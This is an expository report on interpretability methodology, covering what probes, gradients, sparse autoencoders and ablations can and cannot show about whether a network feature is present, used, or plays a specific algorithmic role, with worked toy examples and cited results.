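# What interpretability findings can claim without lesion or intervention experiments, and how to bound labels of algorithmic role

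## Three different claims about a feature in a network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a researcher can record or alter anything inside an artificial network, limited only by computing power, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

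A typical finding in the field is that one can tell a fact about the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, from the numbers at some place inside the network. That the network uses the fact at that place, or that this part of the network is the "subject detector", are further claims that need further evidence.

### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to their values. At the end, the model compares the last token's vector with one vector for each token in its vocabulary and gives the best matches the highest probabilities. An activation is the numbers that a network computes at one place while processing one input,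 such as the vector for "dogs" after the third layer. Pythia-70m, a small open model built with interpretability research in mind, has six layers and vectors of 512 numbers.

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. One token's vector can therefore affect another's only through the heads. A head computes a "query" vector at the receiving token and a "key" vector at each token it can draw on. Where a query and key match well, the head passes a transformed version of that token's content to the receiving token.

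A feature is a property of the input, or else the unit or direction in activation space that researchers take to carry it. Single units often make poor candidates. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite a unit in an image classifier that responds to lipstick and also to wild boars. Sparse autoencoders are a popular remedy. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite an activation h as a much longer list z with only a few dozen non-zero entries, and then to rebuild h from that list. In one common version:

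z = TopK(Wₑh + bₑ)  and  ĥ = W_d z − b_d

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets until the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² is small. Many of the resulting entries respond to something recognisable. For example, researchers at Anthropic found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. But the training objective rewards only sparsity and accurate reconstruction, so a recognisable entry need not correspond to anything the network itself uses.

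A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Decodability is how well a probe predicts the property, whether or not the network uses it. Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of input than to others. An intervention changes an activation while the network runs. Ablation (neuroscientists say "lesion") is an intervention that removes a part or a direction. Erasure removes every trace of a property that a given family of probes can find. Patching replaces an activation with the one from another input or run.

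### Presence, use and role

English verbs agree with their subjects in number. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb has to match "boy" and ignore "keys". A model that reliably prefers "goes" to "go" must somehow get information about the subject to the place where it predicts the verb. Someone who studies how it does this might assert any of the following about a given place in the network:

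1. Presence: a probe can read the subject's number from the activation there.
2. Use: the network relies on that information, at that place, when it chooses the verb.
3. Role: the part performs a particular operation on the number, such as copying it from the noun to the verb's position.

Features that are present in a network but not used are easy to find. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google that fills in missing words. At every layer, linear probes removed nearly all uncertainty about whether a noun was singular or plural. The researchers then erased this information from the subject noun, one layer at a time, and measured how well BERT still chose between verb forms. Erasure made BERT worse at agreement up to the eighth layer, but not after it, because the information had already moved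 on, mostly through other tokens in the sentence. At layer 10, a probe can still read number from the noun, but BERT no longer needs it there for this task.

The same thing occurs at a finer scale in Pythia-70m, where Solinsky and Pakhomov found that more features mark plural nouns than affect the verb when altered. A network may also use information that a given probe misses because the probe was not built to read it in that form. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports cases of both kinds in image models that count objects, including activations that flip the answer when patched even though probes recover little about the count from them.

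Changing a feature can affect the model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use the feature for that behaviour. The Pythia feature 4:mlp:961 strongly promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov set it to a high value at the end of prompts like "The man that the dog sees". When the model ran normally, however, the feature's value there followed the number of the nearer noun ("dog"), not the subject ("man"). So changing the feature can change the verb, but the model doesn't use it to make verbs agree with distant subjects. A claim of use requires evidence both that the activation varies with the property without intervention and that changing the activation changes the behaviour.

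A feature's role is harder still to establish. Removing the plural features from a subject noun made Pythia-70m produce singular verbs, so "promotes plural verbs" would be the natural label for those features. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced the effect onward and found that promotion accounted for the smaller part of it. A plural subject worked mainly by suppressing an output feature that favours singular verbs by default. Either operation would lead to the same result on removal, so removal alone could not distinguish them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat this as a general gap between causal relevance (changing a part changes behaviour) and causal role (which operation the part performs in producing it). They ask researchers to name the supposed operation in advance and derive from it which downstream quantities should change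 and which should not.

A role claim also connects two levels of description. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr to language models. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. The claim "This head copies the subject's number" ties a part to a step of an algorithm. It can be wrong because the part does something else, or because the network doesn't follow an algorithm that includes that step.

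Solinsky and Pakhomov had this difficulty with the algorithm they proposed. They expected the subject noun to carry a number feature, and an attention head at the end of the prompt to find the subject through a "subject" feature shared by its query and key. The head would then copy the noun's number to the end of the prompt, where it would become a signal for a singular or plural verb. They found plausible counterparts for the number and verb features, though nearly all the noun features marked plurals. They did not find the "subject" feature. They took a head that carried much of the influence of a plural noun on a plural-verb feature, and removed each of their autoencoder's 1,024 learned features from its query, one at a time. About 11.0% of these removals cut the influence by more than half, compared with 11.6% of removals of random directions. The head demonstrably carries number, but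 how it picks out the subject remains unknown.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, using refusal as its running example. Let y be 1 when a model refuses a request and 0 when it complies, and let h be the activation at some layer.

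At the level of association, researchers test whether h predicts y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A positive result supports the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer. At the level of intervention, they set h to some value h′, run the rest of the network from there, and compare p(y | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary rate p(y). The "do" means that they set h to that value rather than observed it. A positive result shows that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for a new kind of prompt.

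The counterfactual level concerns a single case, such as whether a model that answered a harmful prompt x₀ would have refused if h had been h′. Here y_{h←h′}(x₀) denotes the model's output for the same prompt under that change.

Why can't a sufficiently accurate probe settle a question about intervention? Take two toy networks that choose a verb. The subject's number n is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, equally often, and each network stores a copy of n in two places, h and g. Network A sets the verb from g, and network B sets it from h. Then:

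- In both networks, p(y = 1 | h = 1) = 1. The activation h predicts the verb perfectly.
- In network B, p(y = 1 | do(h := 1)) = 1, because the verb follows whatever the researcher puts in h.
- In network A, p(y = 1 | do(h := 1)) = 1/2, because the verb still follows g, and g is plural half the time.

Every record of n, h, g and y from ordinary running is identical for the two networks. More data will not separate them, and neither will a better probe. In network A, the number n acts on both h and y and so produces a correlation between them with no path from one to the other. (Causal theorists call such a variable a confounder.)

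The step from intervention to counterfactual fails for a different reason, which is that an average doesn't show how each prompt responded. Suppose an intervention raises refusals from 100 to 600 in a thousand prompts. Between 500 and 600 prompts switched to refusal, since up to 100 of the original refusals may have switched the other way, and the totals don't show which prompts changed. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong when a researcher has the network's weights and can rerun the same prompt with the change in place. They are more convincing when they add that a counterfactual has to specify what stays fixed while h changes, and that an answer for one prompt does not carry over to another without a model of the network's structure.

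Separating these claims is largely a matter of naming the estimand, the quantity that a method targets and whose exact value would answer the question. Lasri and colleagues measured two estimands on the same nouns in the same layers: how much uncertainty about grammatical number a linear probe removes, and how far agreement accuracy falls after number is erased. At layer 10 the first is near its maximum and the second is near zero. These results don't conflict, because they measure different things. Association is enough to show that a feature is present, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention. Claims about its role also rest on interventions, though even an exactly known effect may fit several operations. Choosing among those operations takes further interventions for which they predict different results.

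### What "represents" means

Researchers use the verb "represent" for all of these claims. Hu and colleagues count information as represented when it is decodable, and ask separately whether the computation uses it. Joshi and colleagues hold that decoding refusal from a layer is not enough to say that the model represents refusal there. For nouns at layer 10 of BERT, Hu and colleagues could say that grammatical number is represented but unused, while Joshi and colleagues would decline to say that it is represented, even if they agreed on every measurement.

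*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews the concept of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and describes a first level at which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. This permissive usage is helpful because it ties the word to something measurable and lets computer scientists compare the mathematical properties of different codes without first settling a philosophical question. *Readout Representation* (2025) formalizes the idea with a readout procedure that maps activations to a space of signals, where an activation represents a signal because it conveys information about that signal. But on this usage almost everything represents something, so that a person's heart rate, for example, represents their excitement. The usage also leaves no room for misrepresentation, since a state that responds both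 to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces represents "face or outlet".

Baker and colleagues place a level between containing information and using it, at which the information must be relevant to a goal or in a usable format. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of an object, but only later stages of the visual system hold it in a form that a linear decoder can read. Linear probes usually belong at this intermediate level, because they test whether a simple decoder could extract the property but not whether any part of the network does.

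Those who require a downstream effect want the word "representation" to help explain behaviour. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, reserve the capital letter for information that the system functionally uses, and their experiment shows what the weaker notion can miss. They fitted two regression models that predicted activity in a face-responsive region of the human brain from the same layer of an image classifier, with comparable accuracy. For each regression, they then silenced the 1% of the layer's units that carried the most weight. Across 1,000 image categories, the two patterns of damage to recognition correlated at only 0.149. On more philosophical grounds, Geiger and colleagues tie the content of an internal state to its causal role in a working system, including both its causes and its effects. They warn that laxer ways of matching a network to an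 algorithm may allow too many representational claims.

The strict usage also has drawbacks. Causal effects are hard to isolate, especially in brains, and showing that a state has an effect does not establish what it represents. Baker and colleagues note that biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the animal to snap at prey, but still debate exactly what the region represents.

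Baker and colleagues decline to rank these usages, which is fair in an account of how several disciplines talk, but the ambiguity causes problems when reporting results. In a pilot annotation of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, partly because of verbs like "encodes". The rest of this report therefore uses plainer words. "Decodable" is a claim of presence, "uses" is a claim of causal contribution in ordinary running, and a role label is a claim that something performs a particular operation. "Represents" appears only in reports of other people's claims, with its meaning stated. The noun "representation" is harder to avoid because some authors, including Lasri and colleagues, also use it for the activation vectors themselves, a sense that implies nothing about content.

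Researchers get evidence about the three claims by watching a network run, removing parts of it, and moving activity from one run to another. They base labels for algorithmic roles on some mixture of these methods, and no single method is enough to support such a label.

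## What can be learned without intervening

The easiest way to study a network is to run it normally, record its activations and search them for patterns. With language models this has mostly meant probing, which flourished between 2016 and 2019 according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). In those years researchers found many things that can be read from a network's activations, but they also drew some overconfident conclusions. Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that researchers sometimes took a good probe score to show how the network performs its task.

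### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose someone wants to know whether the vectors in one layer of BERT carry a noun's grammatical number.

1. They collect sentences and label each noun singular or plural.
2. They run BERT on the sentences, leaving its weights alone, and record the vector r at each noun in that layer.
3. They set some nouns aside for testing, preferably so that no noun appears in both groups. Otherwise the probe could simply memorise that "keys" is plural.
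4. They fit the probe to the remaining nouns.
5. They score it on the nouns they set aside.

Lasri and colleagues used a linear probe of the usual form:

p(singular | r) = σ(θᵀr + b)

For BERT, r and θ are lists of 768 numbers. The product θᵀr multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ converts that total, plus an offset b, into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b until the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. So θ defines a direction in activation space, and the probe's output depends only on how far r extends along it.

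The most common score for a probe is accuracy. Another, which Lasri and colleagues reported for BERT, is the uncertainty that the probe removes, H(N) − H(N | R). Here H(N) is the uncertainty about a noun's number without the vector R, and H(N | R) is the uncertainty that remains when the best probe of the chosen kind uses the vector. If half the nouns are plural, H(N) is one bit, and a perfect probe removes all of it. Either score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov asks what to make of an accuracy of 87.8%, for example. If 85% of the nouns are singular, a probe that always answers "singular" does nearly as well.

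People who study single units often measure selectivity instead of training a classifier. One common index for units with non-negative activations is (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the unit's average activations on two classes of input. A unit that averages 0.9 on plural nouns and 0.1 on singular ones scores 0.8. Testing whether highly selective units matter more to the network than others requires removal experiments.

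Reading top-activating examples is even simpler. The researcher runs a large body of text through the network, sorts the passages by how active a unit was, reads the top few dozen and names what they have in common. This is a fine way to get ideas, but it leaves out the passages on which the unit was moderately active, and a different body of text would produce a different list. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites a case from 2021 in which seemingly interpretable units in BERT turned out to be artefacts of one particular dataset.

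### A bit that predicts the output and does nothing

Take a network whose input contains two bits, a and b, which agree 90% of the time. A layer stores both, so h = (a, b), and the output y copies a. Over 1,000 inputs:

| a | b | Number of inputs | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 |

A linear probe that puts all its weight on the second entry of h reads b correctly on all 1,000 inputs. The bit also predicts the network's output, matching it on 900 of the 1,000 inputs. The network outputs 1 on 450 of the 500 inputs with b = 1, so p(y = 1 | b = 1) = 0.9.

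Overwriting the stored b with 1 on every input leaves the output at 1 on 500 inputs, as before, so p(y = 1 | do(b := 1)) = 0.5. Flipping the stored b on every input changes no outputs, but flipping the stored a changes all 1,000.

A careful observer could have found this out without intervening, because the output follows *a* on all 100 inputs where the two bits differ. But the observer has to think of *a* as a candidate, and there have to be inputs on which the bits differ. If they always agreed, the records could not be used to tell which bit the output follows. Toy networks A and B had the same problem, because they stored two identical copies of the subject's number. In a real network each vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, and nobody has a complete list of the candidates for *a*.

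Here the probe correctly detected b, but b was only correlated with what the network used. A probe can also misidentify the property it is meant to detect. It may score well on "plural" by reading something that usually accompanies plurals, such as a final "s". Hewitt and Liang (2019) saw signs of this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their more flexible probe kept mislabelling singular names that end in "s", such as "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspected that it was combining separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" into a distinction that the language model did not make.

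### When the probe learns the task

A probe is a trained model, so with enough flexibility and data it can learn the task from scratch, needing only the word's identity from the activation. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to detect this. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and part-of-speech tagging, where each word gets one of 45 labels such as "plural noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels don't reflect grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

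| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe learned meaningless labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about whether ELMo has organised words by part of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder.

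The gap also ranked ELMo's first two layers in the opposite order from accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes used it there, so the higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer carries more grammar.

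*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters would solve control tasks by returning the label each word had in the training data, and the most common label for unseen words. Hewitt and Liang had also assumed that success on a control task reflects the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially, for all three probing methods it compared, when the activations came from a randomised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations too, and a large gap between linguistic and control accuracy may mean only that word identity is hard to extract from them. The gap is still useful for detecting memorisation, but it is less convincing as a measure of how much grammar a layer contains.

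### Information the network did not need

A simple probe that decodes the right property may be picking up information the network carried over from the input without needing it for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by training networks on tasks for which a property could not matter.

The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs, the researchers selected the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Telling past from present doesn't help a network trained on these pairs, because the main verbs are all in the past tense. They trained comparison networks on an equally large random sample with mixed tenses, then trained probes to read tense from both kinds of network. They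 did the same for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, keeping only singulars.

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property had varied in training. For one typical architecture, the probes identified tense with 82.9% accuracy when it had varied and 82.8% when it had not. The corresponding figures were 79.5% and 78.8% for subject number, and 76.1% and 75.5% for object number. Guessing would have been 50% accurate.

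Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which already encoded grammar from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same architecture from random word vectors, probing accuracy for tense fell to between 63% and 64%, which was still above chance and the same whether or not tense had varied. They then trained networks to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks retain it partly because they have spare capacity.

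The experiment used small networks of a kind no longer in use. Its design is also limited for any network, because keeping tense constant removes the incentive to learn to use it but doesn't guarantee that the trained network ignores it. A present-tense sentence might still shift the output. The experiment does show that we can't infer that a task required tense from the fact that a probe can read tense in the network.

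Information can also remain in a network after the network has used it, as the noun's number does at layer 10 of BERT. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a more recent case in Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model that handles both text and images. A probe on the full activation scored 100% at every layer, but intervening along an axis between visual and linguistic content had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe confined to that axis located the effect better, but only narrowed it to layers 0 through 15.

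### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the task. The analysis tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some false positives were bound to appear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same check to neural networks by running the complete analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question and seeing whether the analysis still finds it.

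For probes, the test works as follows. Train a probe on the real network and note its score. Replace the network's weights with random ones, train a new probe and note that score, and repeat this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With B = 100, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests, each with 100 random networks:

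- **Sentiment of film reviews in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing. None of the layers differed significantly from the random networks, although the later ones were moving in that direction.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m.** From the averaged vectors for a place name, a linear probe predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45 before the first layer had done anything. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the difference from random was clear.

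Layers with random weights scramble their input without destroying it, so a probe can still recover much of the information in the original words. Someone who compares the trained network only with guessing will credit it with all of that information. Comparing it with random networks isolates what training added, but doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. The network may use a film review's sentiment even if a probe could read it from the words alone, and it may not use something that training added.

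Sparse autoencoders also do surprisingly well on networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A separate language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and the researchers scored the description by how well it helped a model recognise where the feature was active. Features from the trained and random networks got similar scores in the largest model, but the random ones did worse in the smallest. An average score for how easy features are to describe misses a difference in what they respond to. In random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later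 layers.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, used a subtler control to test a claim about an algorithm. Coconut is a method for training a language model to reason in internal vectors, or "latent thoughts", instead of written steps. Earlier researchers had found that when the model looked for a path through a graph, these vectors seemed to keep several routes open before settling on the correct one, which they took as a sign of breadth-first search. Aswal and colleagues trained a second model on the same schedule, but gave it fixed filler tokens where Coconut feeds each thought back into the next. The same pattern appeared, so the feedback between thoughts, which was supposed to carry out the search, could not be what produced it. When they removed the thoughts from Coconut, accuracy on the graph problems fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%, but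 accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. The thoughts evidently can matter, but the search-like pattern doesn't indicate which tasks depend on them.

The filler-token model is a stronger control here than an untrained network would have been, because it differs from Coconut only in lacking the feature that was supposed to explain the pattern. An untrained network would also differ in many other ways.

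### When a probe fails

A failed probe shows only that one kind of decoder, with a certain amount of training data, did not extract the information from an activation. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can mean more than a positive one, and Lasri and colleagues make the same point when they call extractability a necessary condition for use. They are right that if information is missing from an activation, the network cannot get it from there, because processing cannot create information. But information is missing in this sense only if no decoder could extract it, and a single failed probe does not establish that.

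In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic with 97 possible answers. The model had a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output step. In some runs it got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. The activations contained the answer in a form that the model's output network could decode but a linear probe usually could not. In other runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded as well.

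A failed probe is good evidence of absence when the probe is at least as flexible as anything in the network that reads the activation. A linear probe nearly meets that standard just before the output of an ordinary language model, where the final step is linear. It falls short in earlier layers, because the layers after them can combine the activation's entries nonlinearly. A probe on one token's activation can also fail because the information is at another token or spread over several.

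### Reading causes off the weights

Neuroscientists rely on lesions partly because they can't see all of the brain's wiring, but someone with a network's weights has the whole computation and can work out what an intervention would do without performing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network and its inputs as a fully accessible causal model, in which each activation is a known function of earlier ones. The toy networks A and B have identical activation records, but a reader can tell them apart by their formulas, because only B's formula for the verb contains h.

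The reply is correct, so a causal claim doesn't always require a lesion. But it doesn't justify causal claims based on a probe, because a probe is trained on the activations without using the later weights. In the two-bit network, the output formula, y = 1·a + 0·b, shows that b has no effect on the output.

The same reasoning works in larger networks when every later part ignores a direction. Suppose that each part that takes in h begins by multiplying it by a matrix Wᵢ, and that Wᵢv = 0 for all of them. Then for any amount α,

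Wᵢ(h + αv) = Wᵢh + αWᵢv = Wᵢh

Changing an activation's component along v does not change the input to any later part of the network, so nothing those parts compute can depend on that component, even if they are nonlinear. If a probe reads a property along v, the network does not use the property there.

Transformers suit this argument fairly well, because their attention heads, their MLPs and the final comparison with the vocabulary all begin with a matrix multiplication. Saurez and colleagues use the same fact to explain linear probing, because anything a linear step extracts must lie in fixed directions regardless of context. This explains why there is often some direction for a probe to find, though it may not be the one the network reads. Exact zeros are rare in practice. With tens of thousands of vocabulary vectors and only 512 dimensions, as in Pythia-70m, there is seldom a direction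 orthogonal to all of them. Most models also rescale each vector to a standard size before using it, so a large addition along v shrinks the components in other directions.

We can sometimes tell from a model's architecture alone that a representation cannot affect an output. After its last layer, BERT predicts a missing verb from the vector at the verb's own position. The noun's vector at that stage has no path to the prediction, so the grammatical number that a probe reads from it cannot affect agreement.

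Where the weights are too tangled to reason through, researchers can compute a gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change. If m is some measure of the output, such as the model's preference for "goes" over "go", then for small ε

m(h + εv) ≈ m(h) + ε ∇m(h)·v

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) checks what a probe has found by breaking the activations just before a model answers "true" or "false" into sparse-autoencoder features. It ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference between the two answers is to each one. Many of the features that the probe relied on looked like readouts with little influence on the answer.

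Gradients are much better evidence of influence than probe weights, but they describe only the effect of very small changes to the activation. A typical nonlinear unit with a threshold, m = max(0, x − 1), has zero gradient at x = 0, yet setting x to 3 raises m to 2. Similarly, if an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to another token's key has almost no effect, but a large change can redirect the head's attention. Gradients can also overstate the effect of a large change. If m = min(x, 0.1), the gradient at x = 0 is 1, but no increase in x from there raises m by more than 0.1.

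Gradients can also mislead when a network has several routes to the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy the input bit, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The output is y = A + B − AB, so its gradient is 1 − B with respect to A and 1 − A with respect to B. When the input is 1, both gradients are zero, even though setting both units to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. Someone who looked only at such inputs might conclude that neither unit matters. On the input 0, each gradient is 1. With two units and two inputs, anyone can try every combination, but in a large network the backup routes may vary with the context, and nobody knows beforehand which combinations to try.

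Gradients are therefore most useful for deciding where to intervene. Aswal and colleagues used them to find the few directions in the latent thoughts to which the model's error was most sensitive, and then changed the activations along those directions.

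## How an ablation is done and checked

An ablation removes something from a running network and measures how the output changes, whereas a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change. The result of an ablation depends on what the researcher puts in place of the removed part, and on whether the information they meant to remove is gone.

### Choosing a target and a replacement

Researchers can ablate a single unit, an attention head, a whole MLP, or a direction or subspace of an activation. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of some directions. Ablating a head tests everything the head contributes, while ablating a direction after some layer tests one component of the combined output of all the parts up to that layer.

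Later layers can't run on a blank, so some number has to replace the old one. Each choice asks something different:

| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | Does the output depend on this part producing its usual values at all? |
| The part's average over many inputs | Does the output depend on how the part varies between inputs? |
| Its value on another input, chosen at random | What happens if the part carries information about the wrong input? |
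| Its value on a matched input, such as the same sentence with other names | Does the output depend on the detail that differs? |
| The constant that does the least harm | How well can the rest of the network do without information from this part? |

Suppose a unit has the value 10 on every input. It carries no information about the current input, so replacing it with its average changes nothing. Replacing it with zero may do a lot of damage, because training fitted the later weights to that constant 10. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly explains that zeroing is harsh in transformers because all the parts write into the same vector, so zeroing one that is irrelevant to the task can disrupt later parts that matter.

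Ablating a part removes the information it carries, which Li and Janson (2024) call "deletion" in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The replacement can also mislead the rest of the network, which they call "spoofing". It can make the network treat the input as a different one, or it can clash with the remaining activity in a way that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing low, they search for the constant replacement that gives the smallest average loss. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage on average, so any extra damage from zeros, averages or random values must be spoofing.

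In GPT-2 small, this was tested on prompts where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median head or MLP, substituting the best constant (the one that does the least damage) did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as using values from random inputs, and 33.0% as much as using the average. So for a typical part, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing did not come from lost information. But if a head supplies the same useful signal on every prompt in the set, the best constant can supply it too, and the head will look unimportant.

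### Projecting out a direction

To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it. For a vector w of length 1,

h′ = h − (h·w)w

If h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h·w = 2.6 and h′ = h − (h·w)w = (1.44, −1.08). Since h′ has no component along w, a probe that reads only along w gives the same answer for every input. Subtracting ((h − μ)·w)w instead, where μ is the mean activation, sets the component to its average rather than to zero. Ablating a subspace means doing the same for each of a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span it.

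When w comes from a probe for some property, it's tempting to say that the projection removes the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a two-number example of why it may not. Let y be 0 or 1, and let the network store it twice, so h = (y, y). Suppose the probe puts all its weight on the first entry. Then w = (1, 0) and

h′ = (0, y)

The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second entry. The network's performance collapses if it reads the first entry and stays the same if it reads the second. Neither result shows how the network would perform without y, because y is still in the activation.

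Projecting out (1, 1)/√2 instead would have worked here, because it turns h into (0, 0) for both values of y. But a probe is trained only to predict y, and many sets of weights do that equally well.

### Refitting the probe

Jiang's remedy is to train a new probe on the ablated activations and see whether it still succeeds. The experiments used three tasks in which a network reads a sequence and gives a running answer:

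- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- S₃: the current order of three objects after a series of shuffles, with six possible orders.
- Dyck: how deeply nested the current position is in a string of brackets, up to ten levels.

Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network on each task: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Each combination of network type and task was trained with four random seeds, for a total of 60 networks, with activations of 128 numbers. The probes read the same quantity that the network had learned to output.

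After Jiang projected out the probe's direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. In the first layer of the Dyck transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. In the last layer of Mamba on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Probes for S₃ and Dyck have several directions because there are several possible answers, and a new probe still worked after Jiang removed all of those directions.

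The behavioural results were misleading in two opposite ways. On Dyck, removing one direction reduced the network's accuracy by close to a third, although the depth was still fully readable. On Parity and S₃, accuracy fell by between 0 and 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the network didn't use the information.

To remove more of it, Jiang turned to iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It works as follows:

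1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance, or until a preset limit.
5. Remove all the collected directions at once.

Jiang performed the last step inside the running network and measured the loss in task accuracy, scaled so that 1 means the network has been reduced to guessing. As a control, Jiang removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. These are some of the averages over four seeds:

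| Task | Model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| S₃ | Transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Dyck | Transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

On Parity and S₃, information that had looked unused now looked essential. Ablating it reduced performance by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while ablating random subspaces reduced it by at most 3.9%.

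The choice of layer gives an independent reason to believe this reversal. In nearly all of these cases Jiang ablated the last layer, and a network's answer has to come through that layer. The network must have been using the information there, so the near-zero losses from removing one direction were false negatives. The size of those losses is less certain, because another comparison in the paper gives single-direction losses on Parity of about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.

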